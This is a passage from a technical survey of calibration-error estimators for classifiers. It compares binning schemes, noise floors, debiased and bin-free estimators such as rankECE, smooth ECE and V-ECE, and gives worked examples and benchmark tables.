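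TorchMetrics' *Calibration Error*, the documentation of another software library, uses the name "RMS calibration error" for an estimate with equal-width bins, so this name does not guarantee adaptive bins either. On the twelve predictions, the two kinds of bins give 0.096 and 0.091, and a table of results would not show which kind the researchers had used.

### A fixed count or a fixed number of bins

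"Equal-count bins" can mean two rules. Nguyen and O'Connor fix how many predictions each bin holds, so a larger test set produces more bins. Other researchers fix the number of bins, often at 15, so each bin holds more predictions as the test set grows.

| Rule | 10,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 predictions per bin | 100 bins, standard error up to 5 points | 500 bins, standard error up to 5 points |
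| 15 equal-count bins | 667 per bin, standard error up to 1.9 points | 3,333 per bin, standard error up to 0.9 points |

If each bin holds a fixed number of images, extra images make the bins narrower, but the accuracy in each one stays just as noisy. Fixing the number of bins instead lets extra images reduce the noise, though the bins stay about as wide. Bins with few images make calibration look worse than it is, and bins with many can make it look better. Nguyen and O'Connor called the fair choice of bin size a major unsolved issue. Readers therefore need to know the bin size or the number of bins when a paper reports using "adaptive binning".

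### Class-by-class versions

The RMS error, as Hendrycks and his co-authors use it, is computed only from the classifier's confidence in the label it chose. Nixon and colleagues object that a doctor may care a great deal about the second or third most likely disease. Their adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses the softmax probabilities for every class, dividing them one class at a time into bins that hold equal numbers of predictions.

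A photograph with outputs of 0.80 for dog, 0.13 for cat and 0.07 for horse contributes one number to each of three lists. Each list holds the outputs for one class over all the images. ACE sorts the list and cuts it into R ranges of equal count. In each range it compares the mean output with the share of images that really belong to the class. With K classes,

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left|\text{acc}(r,k) - \text{conf}(r,k)\right|$$

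where acc(r, k) is that share and conf(r, k) is the mean output. Despite its name, ACE is not the RMS error with adaptive bins. It takes absolute gaps instead of squares, and it tests something closer to class-wise calibration than to calibration of the top label.

Including every output can make the average gap small even when the gap in the top range is large. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images but only 100 from each class. With 15 ranges, each range for the class "apple" holds about 667 outputs, so a good classifier will put nearly all the apple images in the top range. The other 14 ranges contain outputs close to zero for images that are not apples, so their gaps are also close to zero. Averaging over the 15 ranges shrinks a gap of 10 points in the top range to less than 1 point.

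To address this problem, Nixon and colleagues defined a thresholded version, TACE, which drops all outputs below a small value such as 0.01 or 0.001. This removes most of the dilution but adds another parameter to choose. TACE also uses many of the same outputs as the ECE, and Nixon and colleagues found that the two measures respond to recalibration in similar ways.

In *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification* (2023), Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues used ACE on retinal scans, tissue samples and chest X-rays. They left out the RMS error because they considered it highly correlated with the ECE.

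### Does the choice of measure matter?

Nixon and colleagues tested this by building 32 calibration measures from five two-way choices: adaptive or equal-width bins, the largest output or all outputs, class by class or pooled, with or without a threshold, and absolute or squared gaps. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, recalibrated it with eight methods, and ranked the results by each measure.

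The rankings differed widely. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, ranked first by the ECE with equal-width bins but fifth by the RMS error with adaptive bins. The bins caused this drop, not the squaring, because temperature scaling ranked first under both equal-width versions, absolute and squared, and fifth under both adaptive ones. This partly supports Sambyal and colleagues' decision to treat the RMS error and the ECE as near-duplicates, provided that both use the same bins.

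The study then varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 and checked whether each measure kept its ranking of the eight methods. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. (The formula printed in the paper uses absolute differences in rank, and with eight methods it could never fall below 0.62. The reported values do, so they presumably come from the standard formula, which uses squares.)

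| Choice | Mean rank correlation | Alternative | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive bins | 0.59 | Equal-width bins | 0.37 |
| All outputs | 0.60 | Largest output only | 0.36 |
| Class by class | 0.55 | Classes pooled | 0.41 |
| Threshold | 0.50 | No threshold | 0.46 |
| Absolute gaps | 0.54 | Squared gaps | 0.43 |

Nixon and colleagues recommend adaptive bins because of the result in the first row. The advantage is real, but 0.59 is far from 1, so changing the number of bins often changed the ranking of the methods even with adaptive bins. In each of the other four rows, the usual form of the RMS error uses the less stable option.

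They still recommend squared gaps because of another experiment, in which they trained ten models on each of three datasets and tested how well different measures agreed on which models were best calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the measures with squared gaps agreed more than those with absolute gaps (0.60 against 0.43), but on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they agreed less (0.19 against 0.35). Equal-width bins produced more agreement than adaptive ones on all three datasets, so the main evidence for adaptive bins is the test with varying bin numbers, which used one network and one dataset.

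There is better evidence against evaluating calibration with equal-width bins alone. Nixon and colleagues tuned the temperature to minimize each of their measures in turn, then scored the results with the ECE, which uses equal-width bins. On CIFAR-10, the average ECE was 0.010 after tuning for measures with equal-width bins and 0.018 after tuning for adaptive ones. When they scored the same results with the adaptive RMS error, the two groups were almost the same (0.0035 and 0.0034). Much of the apparent advantage of tuning with equal-width bins came from using the same kind of bins for the test.

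*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* has since made such comparisons on a much larger scale, applying 90 bin-based measures and 12 others to 117,702 networks. But stable rankings and agreement between measures are only indirect signs of quality, since a measure that always gave the same wrong ranking would be perfectly stable. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that real test sets provide no true calibration error to compare estimates with. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) addressed this by generating artificial classifier outputs, for which they could compute how far each estimate was from the true value.

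## The errors that binning introduces

Binning can make the measured calibration error too high or too low. Chance moves the accuracy in each bin away from its true value, especially in small bins. Because the gap between accuracy and confidence is squared, deviations in either direction tend to raise the score. Averaging within a bin, especially a large one, lowers the score when the classifier is overconfident on some of the bin's images and underconfident on others, because the gaps cancel.

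### How noise raises the score

A perfectly calibrated classifier has a true RMS calibration error of zero, but its estimated error will almost never be zero, because 100 labels at 95% confidence rarely include exactly 95 correct ones. The size of this false error follows from a short derivation (it is arithmetic, not an experimental finding):

1. A label with confidence c is correct with probability c, so its outcome, coded 1 or 0, has variance c(1 − c).
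2. The gap in a bin is the average of β differences between outcome and confidence. Its expected value is zero, and its variance is the bin's average c(1 − c) divided by β.
3. The expected square of a quantity that averages zero is its variance. Averaging over bins of equal size gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{score}^2\right] = \frac{\text{average of } c(1-c)}{\beta}$$

The square root of this is the noise floor, the score that a perfectly calibrated classifier typically gets from chance alone. If every confidence is 0.95 and each bin holds 100 predictions, the floor is √(0.0475/100), or about 2.2 percentage points. At a confidence of 0.80 it is √(0.16/100), or 4 points. These are the highest values for those mean confidences, because the average of c(1 − c) is smaller when confidences vary around the same mean.

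Real confidences do vary, and most are close to 1. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, fitted a smooth distribution to the confidences of each of ten trained networks. Putting three of those distributions into the formula gives these noise floors for 10,000 test images:

| Network and images | Average c(1 − c) | Floor, bins of 100 | Floor, 15 equal-count bins |
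|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.012 | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 2.1 points | 0.8 points |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.075 | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |

If a network is overconfident, recalibration will lower its confidences and usually raise the floor a little.

The squares of the noise and the true calibration error add together, so noise distorts the score most for well-calibrated classifiers. With a noise floor of 2.2 points, a true error of 10 points typically produces a score of 10.2, while a true error of 1 point produces a score of 2.4.

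Small differences between good classifiers may therefore be noise. With 100 bins of 100 images and every confidence at 0.95, the score of a perfectly calibrated classifier varies by about 0.15 points from one test set to another, so two such classifiers could easily differ by 0.2 or 0.3 points. Larger differences can mislead too, because the floor depends on accuracy. A perfectly calibrated classifier can score 4 points if it is right 80% of the time and 2.2 points if it is right 95% of the time.

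The formula does not include the test-set size, so a larger test set does not lower the floor if the count per bin is fixed. With 100 predictions per bin, the floor is 2.2 points for both 10,000 and 50,000 images, though the score varies less around it with the larger set. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, prove that noise changes the expected squared score by at most the number of bins divided by the number of predictions, which stays constant when the count per bin is fixed. In their simulations and their tests on programs that judge product reviews, an average of 20 predictions per bin gave scores that were still too high on the largest samples.

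Noise can also favour the less useful of two forecasters. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares two perfectly calibrated forecasters. One states the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the other always states 50%. With 10,000 events and 100 equal-width bins, the informative forecaster has a noise floor of 4.1 points. The other has a floor of only 0.5 points because all its predictions fall in one bin. Adaptive bins of 100 predictions each split those identical predictions into 100 bins and raise that floor to 5 points, so the informative forecaster ranks better.

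### How wide bins hide errors

Suppose an adaptive bin holds 50 predictions at 0.90 confidence and 50 at 0.98, and the classifier's true accuracy is 94% at both levels. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are +0.04 and −0.04, so they cancel when the bin is averaged. Apart from noise, the bin adds nothing to the measured calibration error, although the true RMS error in the bin is 0.04. Someone who accepts every label above 0.95 confidence without a check would accept the labels at 0.98 expecting 2% of them to be wrong, when the true error rate is 6%.

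The lost amount follows from the same rule about variances that links the RMS error to the ECE. Within any bin,

$$\text{average squared gap} = (\text{average gap})^2 + \text{variance of the gaps}$$

A binned score includes only the first term on the right. Kumar and colleagues prove the general result that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. Splitting the bins into smaller ones moves the measured error closer to the true error or leaves it unchanged.

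They also show that, for any set of bins chosen in advance, the binned error can be exactly zero while the true error is at least 0.49. In their example, all the confidences lie very close to 0.5. In each bin, roughly the lower half of the predictions are always right and the upper half always wrong, with the dividing point chosen so that the bin's accuracy equals its mean confidence. This makes the binned error zero, although every confidence is off by about 0.5.

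No sensible classifier behaves like this, but the example rules out any guarantee based on a binned score alone. Other estimators have the same problem. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that, without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence, every estimator has a large average error for some relationship between the two, however large the test set.

Kumar and colleagues looked for hidden error in a VGG16 network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They recalibrated it by fitting an S-shaped curve to its confidences, then measured the RMS error on 25,000 other images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 equal-count bins and at least twice that with finer bins. They concluded that 15 bins had hidden at least half of the error. This is plausible, but noise also grows with the number of bins. At this accuracy and test-set size, noise alone could produce a measured error of up to 0.03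 with 100 bins, so the rise doesn't establish how much error the coarse bins had hidden.

### Choosing the bin size

For equal-count bins, both errors fit into one equation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{score}^2\right] = \text{true error}^2 - \text{variance of gaps within bins} + \frac{\text{refinement}}{\beta}$$

The last term is the noise. It contains the refinement because a label with true accuracy p has variance p(1 − p), whether or not the classifier is calibrated. Putting each prediction in its own bin prevents gaps between confidence and accuracy from cancelling, but makes the noise as large as it can be. A single bin for the whole test set almost eliminates the noise, but lets overconfidence in some predictions cancel underconfidence in others.

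Suppose a classifier's confidences on 10,000 images are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, while its accuracy rises steadily from 60% to 90%. It is underconfident at the bottom and overconfident at the top, and its true RMS error is 5.8 points. The equation gives these results:

| Bins | Images per bin | Score without noise | Noise alone | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
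| 2 | 5,000 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 667 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 20 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 11.1 |

Five bins are enough here because the gap between confidence and accuracy changes slowly. Averaging within bins of 100 predictions, the usual size for the RMS error, hides almost no miscalibration, but it overstates the error by about a quarter.

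A gap that changes quickly needs far more bins. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives an example for forecasts of continuous quantities, with 5,000 samples and an error that swings up and down 50 times across the probability scale. With 50 equal-width bins, each bin covers one full swing, so the error cancels out within each bin. Kipnis calculates that a test can use up to 303 bins before noise pushes its combined rate of false alarms and misses above 10%. The best number of bins may therefore be 5 or 300, depending on how quickly the gap changes, which nobody knows before measuring it.

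In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived limits on both errors for the ECE, assuming that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. For both equal-width and equal-count bins, the number of bins that minimizes their limit on the total error grows as the cube root of the test-set size. A test set eight times as large should therefore have twice as many bins, with four times as many images per bin. This rule lies between the two common ones, a fixed number of images per bin and a fixed number of bins. Even with the best number of bins, eight times as much data only halves the limit on the total error.

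*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* found that, for image classifiers after temperature scaling, the ECE doubled when the number of bins rose from 15 to 100 and quintupled at 500. The two sets of scores were barely correlated. Before temperature scaling, the rise was smaller. This is the pattern to expect from noise. In equal-count bins, noise grows with the square root of the number of bins (by a factor of 2.6 from 15 to 100 and 5.8 from 15 to 500), and it matters most once recalibration has removed most of the real error.

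Lu and colleagues compared temperature-scaled versions of one small network, each trained on a different part of CIFAR-100. Changing from 5 bins to 2,000 reversed the relationship between the usual calibration error and the quality of the predictions. With 10,000 test images, 2,000 bins hold five images each on average, so the calibration error computed from them is mostly noise.

Small groups of images have the same problem. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) examined individual ImageNet classes, with 1,300 images each. For every class examined, even modest changes in the number of bins greatly changed the calibration error, with both equal-width and equal-count bins, and the plots did not show which number of bins was right.

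*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which compares recalibration methods for networks that label every pixel of an image, provides a counterexample. The ECE changed little between 20 and 50 bins for most methods, and the methods' ranking stayed the same. This is probably because each image supplies many predictions, though neighbouring pixels are not independent. A second measure in the study, which weights every bin equally however few pixels it holds, was more sensitive to the number of bins.

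### Simulations with a known error

Roelofs and colleagues based their simulated classifiers on the outputs of ten networks, covering four designs and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). For each network they fitted two curves, one for how often each confidence occurs and one for how accuracy depends on confidence. They could then calculate the true calibration error of a simulated classifier from these curves.

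They next drew artificial test sets of various sizes from the curves, computed the calibration error of each with 15 bins, and repeated this 1,000 times. The bias is the average computed error minus the true error. They called their measure the ECE but squared the gaps, so the results apply directly to the RMS error.

Equal-count bins had a smaller bias than equal-width bins on all three datasets. The advantage was clearest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the confidences are most crowded near 1, and smaller on ImageNet, where they are more spread out. This result is stronger support for adaptive bins than the stability of rankings that Nixon and colleagues measured, because bias is measured by comparing scores with a known answer.

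The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated classifiers. With 5,000 samples, equal-width bins could still give them a measured error of about 2 points, close to the 2.2 points that the noise formula predicts for 15 bins and confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 200 samples, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

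Roelofs and colleagues also asked how large a test set must be to reveal miscalibration. With a 5% chance of a false alarm about a perfectly calibrated classifier, detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, which is more than many medical test sets contain. With fewer than 500 samples, the error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably.

The simulated classifiers only approximate the real ones. For ResNet-152 on ImageNet, the score was 6.9% on the real outputs and averaged 9.3% in the simulations, and across the ten networks the two differed by 0.7 to 3.4 points. This does not undermine the comparison between types of bins, because the researchers compared each estimate with the true error of its own simulation. A more serious limitation is that all the fitted accuracy curves rise smoothly, so the gap between confidence and accuracy never swings back and forth within a bin.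 The simulations therefore tested the bins mainly for noise and much less for the error that binning hides.

### Adding bins while accuracy rises

The best number of bins in these simulations grew with the size of the test set and depended on the classifier, so Roelofs and colleagues proposed a rule that chooses the number from the data. The rule assumes that a classifier's true accuracy never falls as its confidence rises. If a bin is less accurate than the one below it, the likely cause is chance, which means the bins have become too small.

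The rule starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time until a bin is less accurate than the one below it, then returns to the previous number of bins. For example, four bins might have accuracies of 58%, 82%, 93% and 97%, while five bins have 54%, 83%, 81%, 97% and 98%. The third of the five bins is less accurate than the second, so the rule gives four bins.

In the simulations based on real networks, this rule with equal-count bins had the lowest bias overall, and it helped most on small test sets. The researchers also used it to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten networks. Their choice matched the one based on the fitted curves for seven networks, compared with three when they used the standard 15 equal-width bins.

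The simulations suit the rule because their accuracy curves always rise, as the rule assumes. The rule does less well on perfectly calibrated classifiers, for which four bins or fewer would be best but it usually chooses more. An estimator that subtracts the expected noise had less bias in that case. The rule can also give two classifiers different numbers of bins, and therefore different noise floors, which makes them harder to compare.

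### What to report with a score

Researchers who report a calibration error should also report the bin size, the size of the test set, whether the bins are equal-width or equal-count, and how they chose the number of bins. For equal-count bins, a reader can then calculate the highest possible noise floor from the bin size β and the accuracy A, as √(A(1 − A)/β), without seeing the confidences. For a classifier with 95% accuracy and bins of 100, that is 2.2 points, and some published scores are not far above their floor. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* recommends giving results for several numbers of bins after recalibration, which takes almost no extra work.

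The score should also come with a confidence interval. Researchers often compute one with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test set and recomputes the score. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contain the true error less often than they should, especially when that error is small. They derived an interval for the squared RMS error that accounts for this problem and can include zero. An interval that includes zero means the test data are consistent with a calibrated classifier. With 500 images, this is weak evidence of calibration, because a true error of several points could easily go undetected.

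## Estimators that correct or replace the bins

Chance makes a binned score too high, but the average excess is predictable, so an estimator can subtract it. This correction doesn't fix the other error of binning, which is that overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel. Several newer estimators avoid bins.

### Subtracting the expected noise

In a bin of n predictions with true accuracy p, noise adds p(1 − p)/n to the squared gap on average. Nobody knows p, but a(1 − a)/(n − 1), where a is the measured accuracy, has the right value on average. (The divisor is n − 1 because a(1 − a) tends to be slightly smaller than p(1 − p).) The debiased estimator of Kumar and colleagues subtracts this quantity from the squared gap in every bin:

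$$\text{estimated squared error} = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{n_i}{N}\left[(a_i-c_i)^2-\frac{a_i(1-a_i)}{n_i-1}\right]$$

For the twelve predictions in the earlier example, the calculation is:

| Mean confidence | Accuracy | Squared gap | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.580 | 0.50 | 0.0064 | 0.0833 | −0.0769 |
| 0.895 | 0.75 | 0.0210 | 0.0625 | −0.0415 |
| 0.991 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0 | +0.0001 |

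The average of the results is −0.039. A true squared error cannot be negative, so the negative estimate means only that the gaps are no larger than chance alone would produce. It has no real square root, so it is sensible to report an RMS error of zero. Without the correction, the same predictions gave an RMS error of 0.096.

The correction matters on large test sets too. In the earlier example with 10,000 images and a true RMS error of 5.8 points, the expected score was 7.2 with 100 bins and 11.1 with 500. Subtracting the noise brings both to about 5.8.

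Kumar and colleagues took the correction from meteorology and proved how much data it saves. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of images proportional to the number of bins to estimate the squared error to within half of its true value, while the debiased estimator needs a number proportional to the square root of the number of bins. Using four times as many bins therefore requires four times as many images without the correction, but only twice as many with it.

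Subtracting the expected excess helps because noise raises the expected squared gap in every bin, and these excesses add up. The random deviations that remain can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with 100 equal bins, the expected excess in the score is about seven times the score's standard deviation, so subtracting it removes most of the error caused by noise.

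The proof requires each bin to hold at least half as many predictions as the average bin. Equal-count bins meet this condition, but equal-width bins usually do not, which is another reason to prefer adaptive binning.

Kumar and colleagues also tried the estimator on a network trained on CIFAR-10, which they had recalibrated to output only 10 or 100 different probabilities per class. They treated 7,000 images as the whole population, so that they knew the true calibration error, and drew 1,000 samples from these images. The debiased estimates were much closer to the true error than the uncorrected estimates, especially for small samples and for 100 bins.

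They propose a similar correction for the ECE, with good experimental results but no proof. The absolute gap is harder to estimate, and Berta and colleagues show why with a model that always states a probability of 50%. The average result of any estimator applied to n labels is a polynomial in the true accuracy p. The absolute gap |p − 0.5| has a corner at 0.5, and no polynomial has a corner, so no estimator can be right on average for every p. The squared gap (p − 0.5)² is a polynomial, and the debiased estimator is right on average for it, which is another argument for squaring the gaps.

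### Multiplying neighbouring predictions

Smaller bins leave less room for gaps to cancel. Chatterjee and Barber go almost as far as possible in that direction with rankECE, an estimator from September 2026 that compares each prediction only with its neighbours. It has four steps:

1. Sort the predictions by confidence.
2. For each one, subtract the confidence from the outcome (1 if the label is right, 0 if it is wrong). The result is the residual.
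3. Multiply each residual by the next one in the list.
4. Add up the products and divide by the number of predictions.

With outcomes yᵢ and confidences cᵢ in sorted order, this is

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(y_i-c_i)(y_{i+1}-c_{i+1})$$

An example with two independent labels, each with a confidence of 0.80 and a true accuracy of 0.70, shows why this works. Each residual is +0.20 with probability 0.7 and −0.80 with probability 0.3, so its average is −0.10. Because the labels are independent, the average product of their residuals is the product of the averages, 0.01, which equals the squared calibration gap. Squaring a single residual would instead give 0.22 on average, because it adds the label's variance, 0.21.

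Neighbours in a sorted list do not have exactly the same confidence, so their gaps g₁ and g₂ may differ. Their expected product is g₁g₂, which is at most the average of g₁² and g₂². Each prediction belongs to at most two pairs and adds at most half its squared gap to the bound for each, so the expected total cannot exceed the sum of the squared gaps. So rankECE cannot overestimate the squared error on average, though it can by chance on a particular test set.

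For the twelve predictions, the first six residuals are −0.42, +0.45, −0.63, +0.28, +0.19 and −0.88. The other six are positive and shrink from 0.07 to 0.001. Right and wrong predictions mostly alternate at the low-confidence end of the list, so the large products of neighbouring residuals are nearly all negative. The products sum to −0.821, and dividing by twelve gives −0.068.

Like the debiased estimate, this result shows no miscalibration, but it is very weak evidence that the classifier is calibrated. If the classifier were perfectly calibrated, rankECE would average zero for these twelve confidences, with a standard deviation of about 0.039. A true RMS error of 20 percentage points would raise that average by 0.2² = 0.04, which is only about one standard deviation.

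The rankECE estimator can underestimate the squared calibration error. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the average shortfall is at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of predictions and V is the total amount by which the gap between accuracy and confidence moves up and down along the confidence scale. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, V is at most 2. With 10,000 images, the average shortfall is then at most 0.0003, enough to lower an RMS error of 5.8 points to 5.5.

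They also construct a case in which ordinary bins underestimate the error. The accuracy alternates between 20 points above the confidence and 20 points below it, over 25 cycles. The true RMS error is 20 points, but ten bins give at most 12.6 even with unlimited data, wherever their edges lie. With 10,000 predictions, the expected value of rankECE corresponds to an RMS error of at least 19.5 points.

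This sensitivity comes with more random error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 10,000 predictions with confidences near 95%. By Chatterjee and Barber's variance formula, rankECE has a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The debiased estimator with 100 bins has a standard deviation of about 0.00007. Taking square roots to put these on the scale of the RMS error gives 2.2 points and 0.8 points. The debiased estimator therefore seems better for a classifier whose gap changes slowly, and rankECE for one whose gap might change quickly.

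In simulations and in tests on four language models that judge product reviews, rankECE was closer to the reference value than binned estimates were under several rules for choosing the number of bins. These comparisons average results over 100 samples, which hides most of the random error in an estimate from a single test set. The reference value for the language models was itself an estimate, a debiased binned score computed on 50,000 reviews.

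### Why no estimator works for every classifier

A classifier whose confidences are all close to 50% but never exactly the same could be calibrated, with every label having a 50% chance of being right. Alternatively, each confidence value could have a fixed outcome, so that labels at 0.50013 are always right and labels at 0.50014 always wrong, with the outcomes scattered at random among the values. The true squared calibration error is zero in the first case and about 0.25 in the second.

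A test set contains only one label for each confidence value, so the labels look like coin tosses in both cases. Any estimator will therefore give the same answer on average in both, and must be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them. Collecting more images does not help, because each adds a new confidence value with only one label.

Chatterjee and Barber give a general lower bound on this unavoidable error. If a classifier can output every confidence in some interval around c, then for any estimator and any size of test set, there is a distribution of images and labels for which the estimator's average error is at least c(1 − c)/2.

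*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* points out that requiring accuracy to change continuously with confidence does not remove the problem, because a continuous curve can still swing up and down between neighbouring predictions. For any fixed classifier, rankECE approaches the true error as the test set grows, but without an assumption about the curve, nobody can say how many images are enough.

*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* derives an upper bound on the absolute calibration error by assuming a limit on how much the curve of accuracy against confidence rises and falls in total. In practice the assumption need not be strong, because training rewards a classifier for separating right answers from wrong ones, so accuracy can reasonably be expected to rise with confidence. The method fits a step-shaped curve to some of the test data, with a penalty for each rise or fall. On the rest of the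 data, it measures the average distance between the fitted curve and the confidences, then adds an allowance for chance and for errors in the fitted curve. The bound holds with a probability that the user chooses, such as 95%, but no finite sample can confirm the assumption about the true curve.

The same paper describes a way to avoid the assumption by changing the classifier so that a small random amount is added to each confidence. This mixes predictions with nearby confidences, so accuracy can't jump abruptly as confidence changes. If the typical shift is about one percentage point, a change of 0.1 points in confidence can alter the accuracy by at most 5 points. The classifier lost almost no performance in the experiments. The guarantee applies to the altered confidences, so the classifier has to use those in operation too.

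Kumar and colleagues let the classifier output only a limited number of confidences, so that each value occurs many times and its accuracy can be measured. Their method fits a smooth recalibration curve, divides the recalibrated confidences into equal-count bins, and replaces each confidence with its bin's average. When they recalibrated a CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 images and 100 bins per class, the calibration error was 35% lower than with histogram binning, an older method that outputs the observed frequency in each bin. However, the classifier no longer distinguishes between images in the same bin.

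### Smoothing instead of binning

Even the true ECE can change sharply when the confidences barely change. If a classifier gives every image a confidence of 0.500 and is right half the time, its ECE is zero. Raising the confidence to 0.501 for the images it labels correctly and lowering it to 0.499 for the others increases the ECE to 0.499, because every label at 0.501 is now right and every label at 0.499 is wrong.

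Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, propose a measure that changes gradually in such cases. It uses a kernel, a bell-shaped weighting curve that gives nearby predictions more influence than distant ones:

1. Calculate the residual of each prediction, as for rankECE.
2. At each point t on the confidence scale, add up all the residuals, weighted by how close their confidences are to t, and divide by the number of predictions.
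3. Take the absolute value of the result at each point.
4. Add up these values over the whole scale by integration.

With a kernel K of width σ, the formula is

$$\text{smooth ECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_\sigma(t,c_i)\,(y_i-c_i)\right|dt$$

Near the ends of the scale, part of the bell curve would fall below 0 or above 1, so the method folds that part back into the range. This matters for image classifiers because many of their confidences are close to 1.

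The kernel width σ is the equivalent of bin width in other estimators, but the user does not have to choose it. Widening the kernel never raises the score, so the score equals the width at exactly one value of σ. Lane notes that binary search finds this value quickly. A classifier with a score of 0.05 therefore gets a kernel with a width of 0.05, and a better-calibrated one gets a narrower kernel that shows more detail.

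In the example with confidences of 0.499 and 0.501, the smooth ECE is about 0.02 instead of 0.499. Błasiok and Nakkiran consider this more appropriate because a tiny change to the confidences would make the classifier calibrated. More generally, they prove that any classifier can be made perfectly calibrated by moving its confidences by an average of at most the score plus the kernel width, which is twice the score because the two are equal.

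With unlimited data, the smooth ECE is never higher than the true ECE, but on a finite test set, noise can make it higher. The smooth ECE measures absolute gaps, so it is not a substitute for the RMS error.

### Testing a recalibration on held-out predictions

*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) explains the noise in binned scores as a form of overfitting. Suppose we recalibrate a classifier by adding a constant to the confidences in each bin, and choose the constants that minimize the Brier score on the test set. The best constants are the measured gaps between accuracy and average confidence, and their average size is the binned ECE. A binned score is therefore the size of a recalibration fitted to the same labels used to assess calibration. Part of that recalibration corrects real miscalibration, and the rest fits chance variation in those labels.

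Kängsepp and colleagues reduce the overfitting by choosing the number of bins with cross-validation, fitting the bins on part of the test set and checking them on another part. They also replace bins with smoother recalibration curves, which in their experiments were typically closer to the true relationship between confidence and accuracy.

V-ECE, the estimator of Berta and colleagues, goes further and calculates the score itself on predictions that the recalibration has not used:

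1. Divide the test set into five parts.
2. Set one part aside and fit a recalibration on the other four.
3. Apply it to the part set aside and measure how much the predictions improve.
4. Repeat this for each part, average the improvements, and replace a negative average with zero.

For the squared calibration error, the improvement is the fall in the Brier score. The best possible recalibration would lower that score by exactly the squared error, and a fitted one can do no better on average. It also cannot benefit from memorizing chance patterns, because it has not seen the labels in the part set aside. The estimate is therefore a lower bound in expectation. (Replacing negative values with zero weakens this guarantee slightly, by no more than the estimate's standard deviation.)

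The absolute error is much easier for V-ECE to estimate than the squared error, because the recalibration only has to move each confidence in the right direction. V-ECE adds the residual if the recalibration raises the confidence and subtracts it if the recalibration lowers it. Suppose the confidence is 0.80 and the true accuracy is 0.70. A recalibration that lowers the confidence to 0.75 and one that lowers it to 0.60 both give the correct absolute gap of 0.10 on average. With the Brier score, the first recovers three-quarters of the squared gap and the second recovers none of it.

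A crude version of this can be applied to the twelve predictions by splitting them into odd and even positions in the sorted list. A recalibration is fitted to each half, with one direction of adjustment below 0.8 and another above. The one fitted to the odd half lowers the low confidences and raises the high ones, and the one fitted to the even half does the opposite. Each makes the predictions in the other half worse, and the average result is −0.24, which is set to zero.

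The recalibration starts with temperature scaling and then refines the result with many small decision trees. It takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 predictions, compared with a tenth of a millisecond for equal-count bins, but this is still quick for a test that people run only occasionally.

For safety purposes, a lower bound on calibration error is useful evidence that a classifier is miscalibrated, but much less useful as evidence that it is calibrated, since a low value may only mean that the recalibration missed some of the error. Showing that a classifier is calibrated requires an upper bound like the one in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*.

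### How the estimators compare

Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on 176 binary classifiers and five on 168 multiclass classifiers, using predictions from the existing CalArena collection. To know the true calibration error, they fitted a flexible model to each classifier's results on separate data and treated its curve of outcomes as the truth. They then replaced the real test labels with random ones drawn from that curve, which made the data semi-synthetic. They drew the labels three times, giving 528 binary test sets.

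The figures below come from the paper's detailed tables, which differ slightly from its main text. "Miss" is the total size of an estimator's errors as a share of the total true calibration error, and "too high" is the share of test sets on which its estimate exceeded the true value. The binned estimators use 15 bins.

| Estimator (binary classifiers) | Absolute error: miss | Too high | Squared error: miss | Too high |
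|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE | 22% | 27% | 25% | 16% |
| Debiased, equal-width bins | – | – | 25% | 45% |
| Equal-count bins | 28% | 75% | 38% | 66% |
| Equal-width bins | 34% | 88% | 77% | 94% |
| Smooth ECE | 37% | 87% | – | – |
| Kernel regression | 88% | 97% | 289% | 98% |

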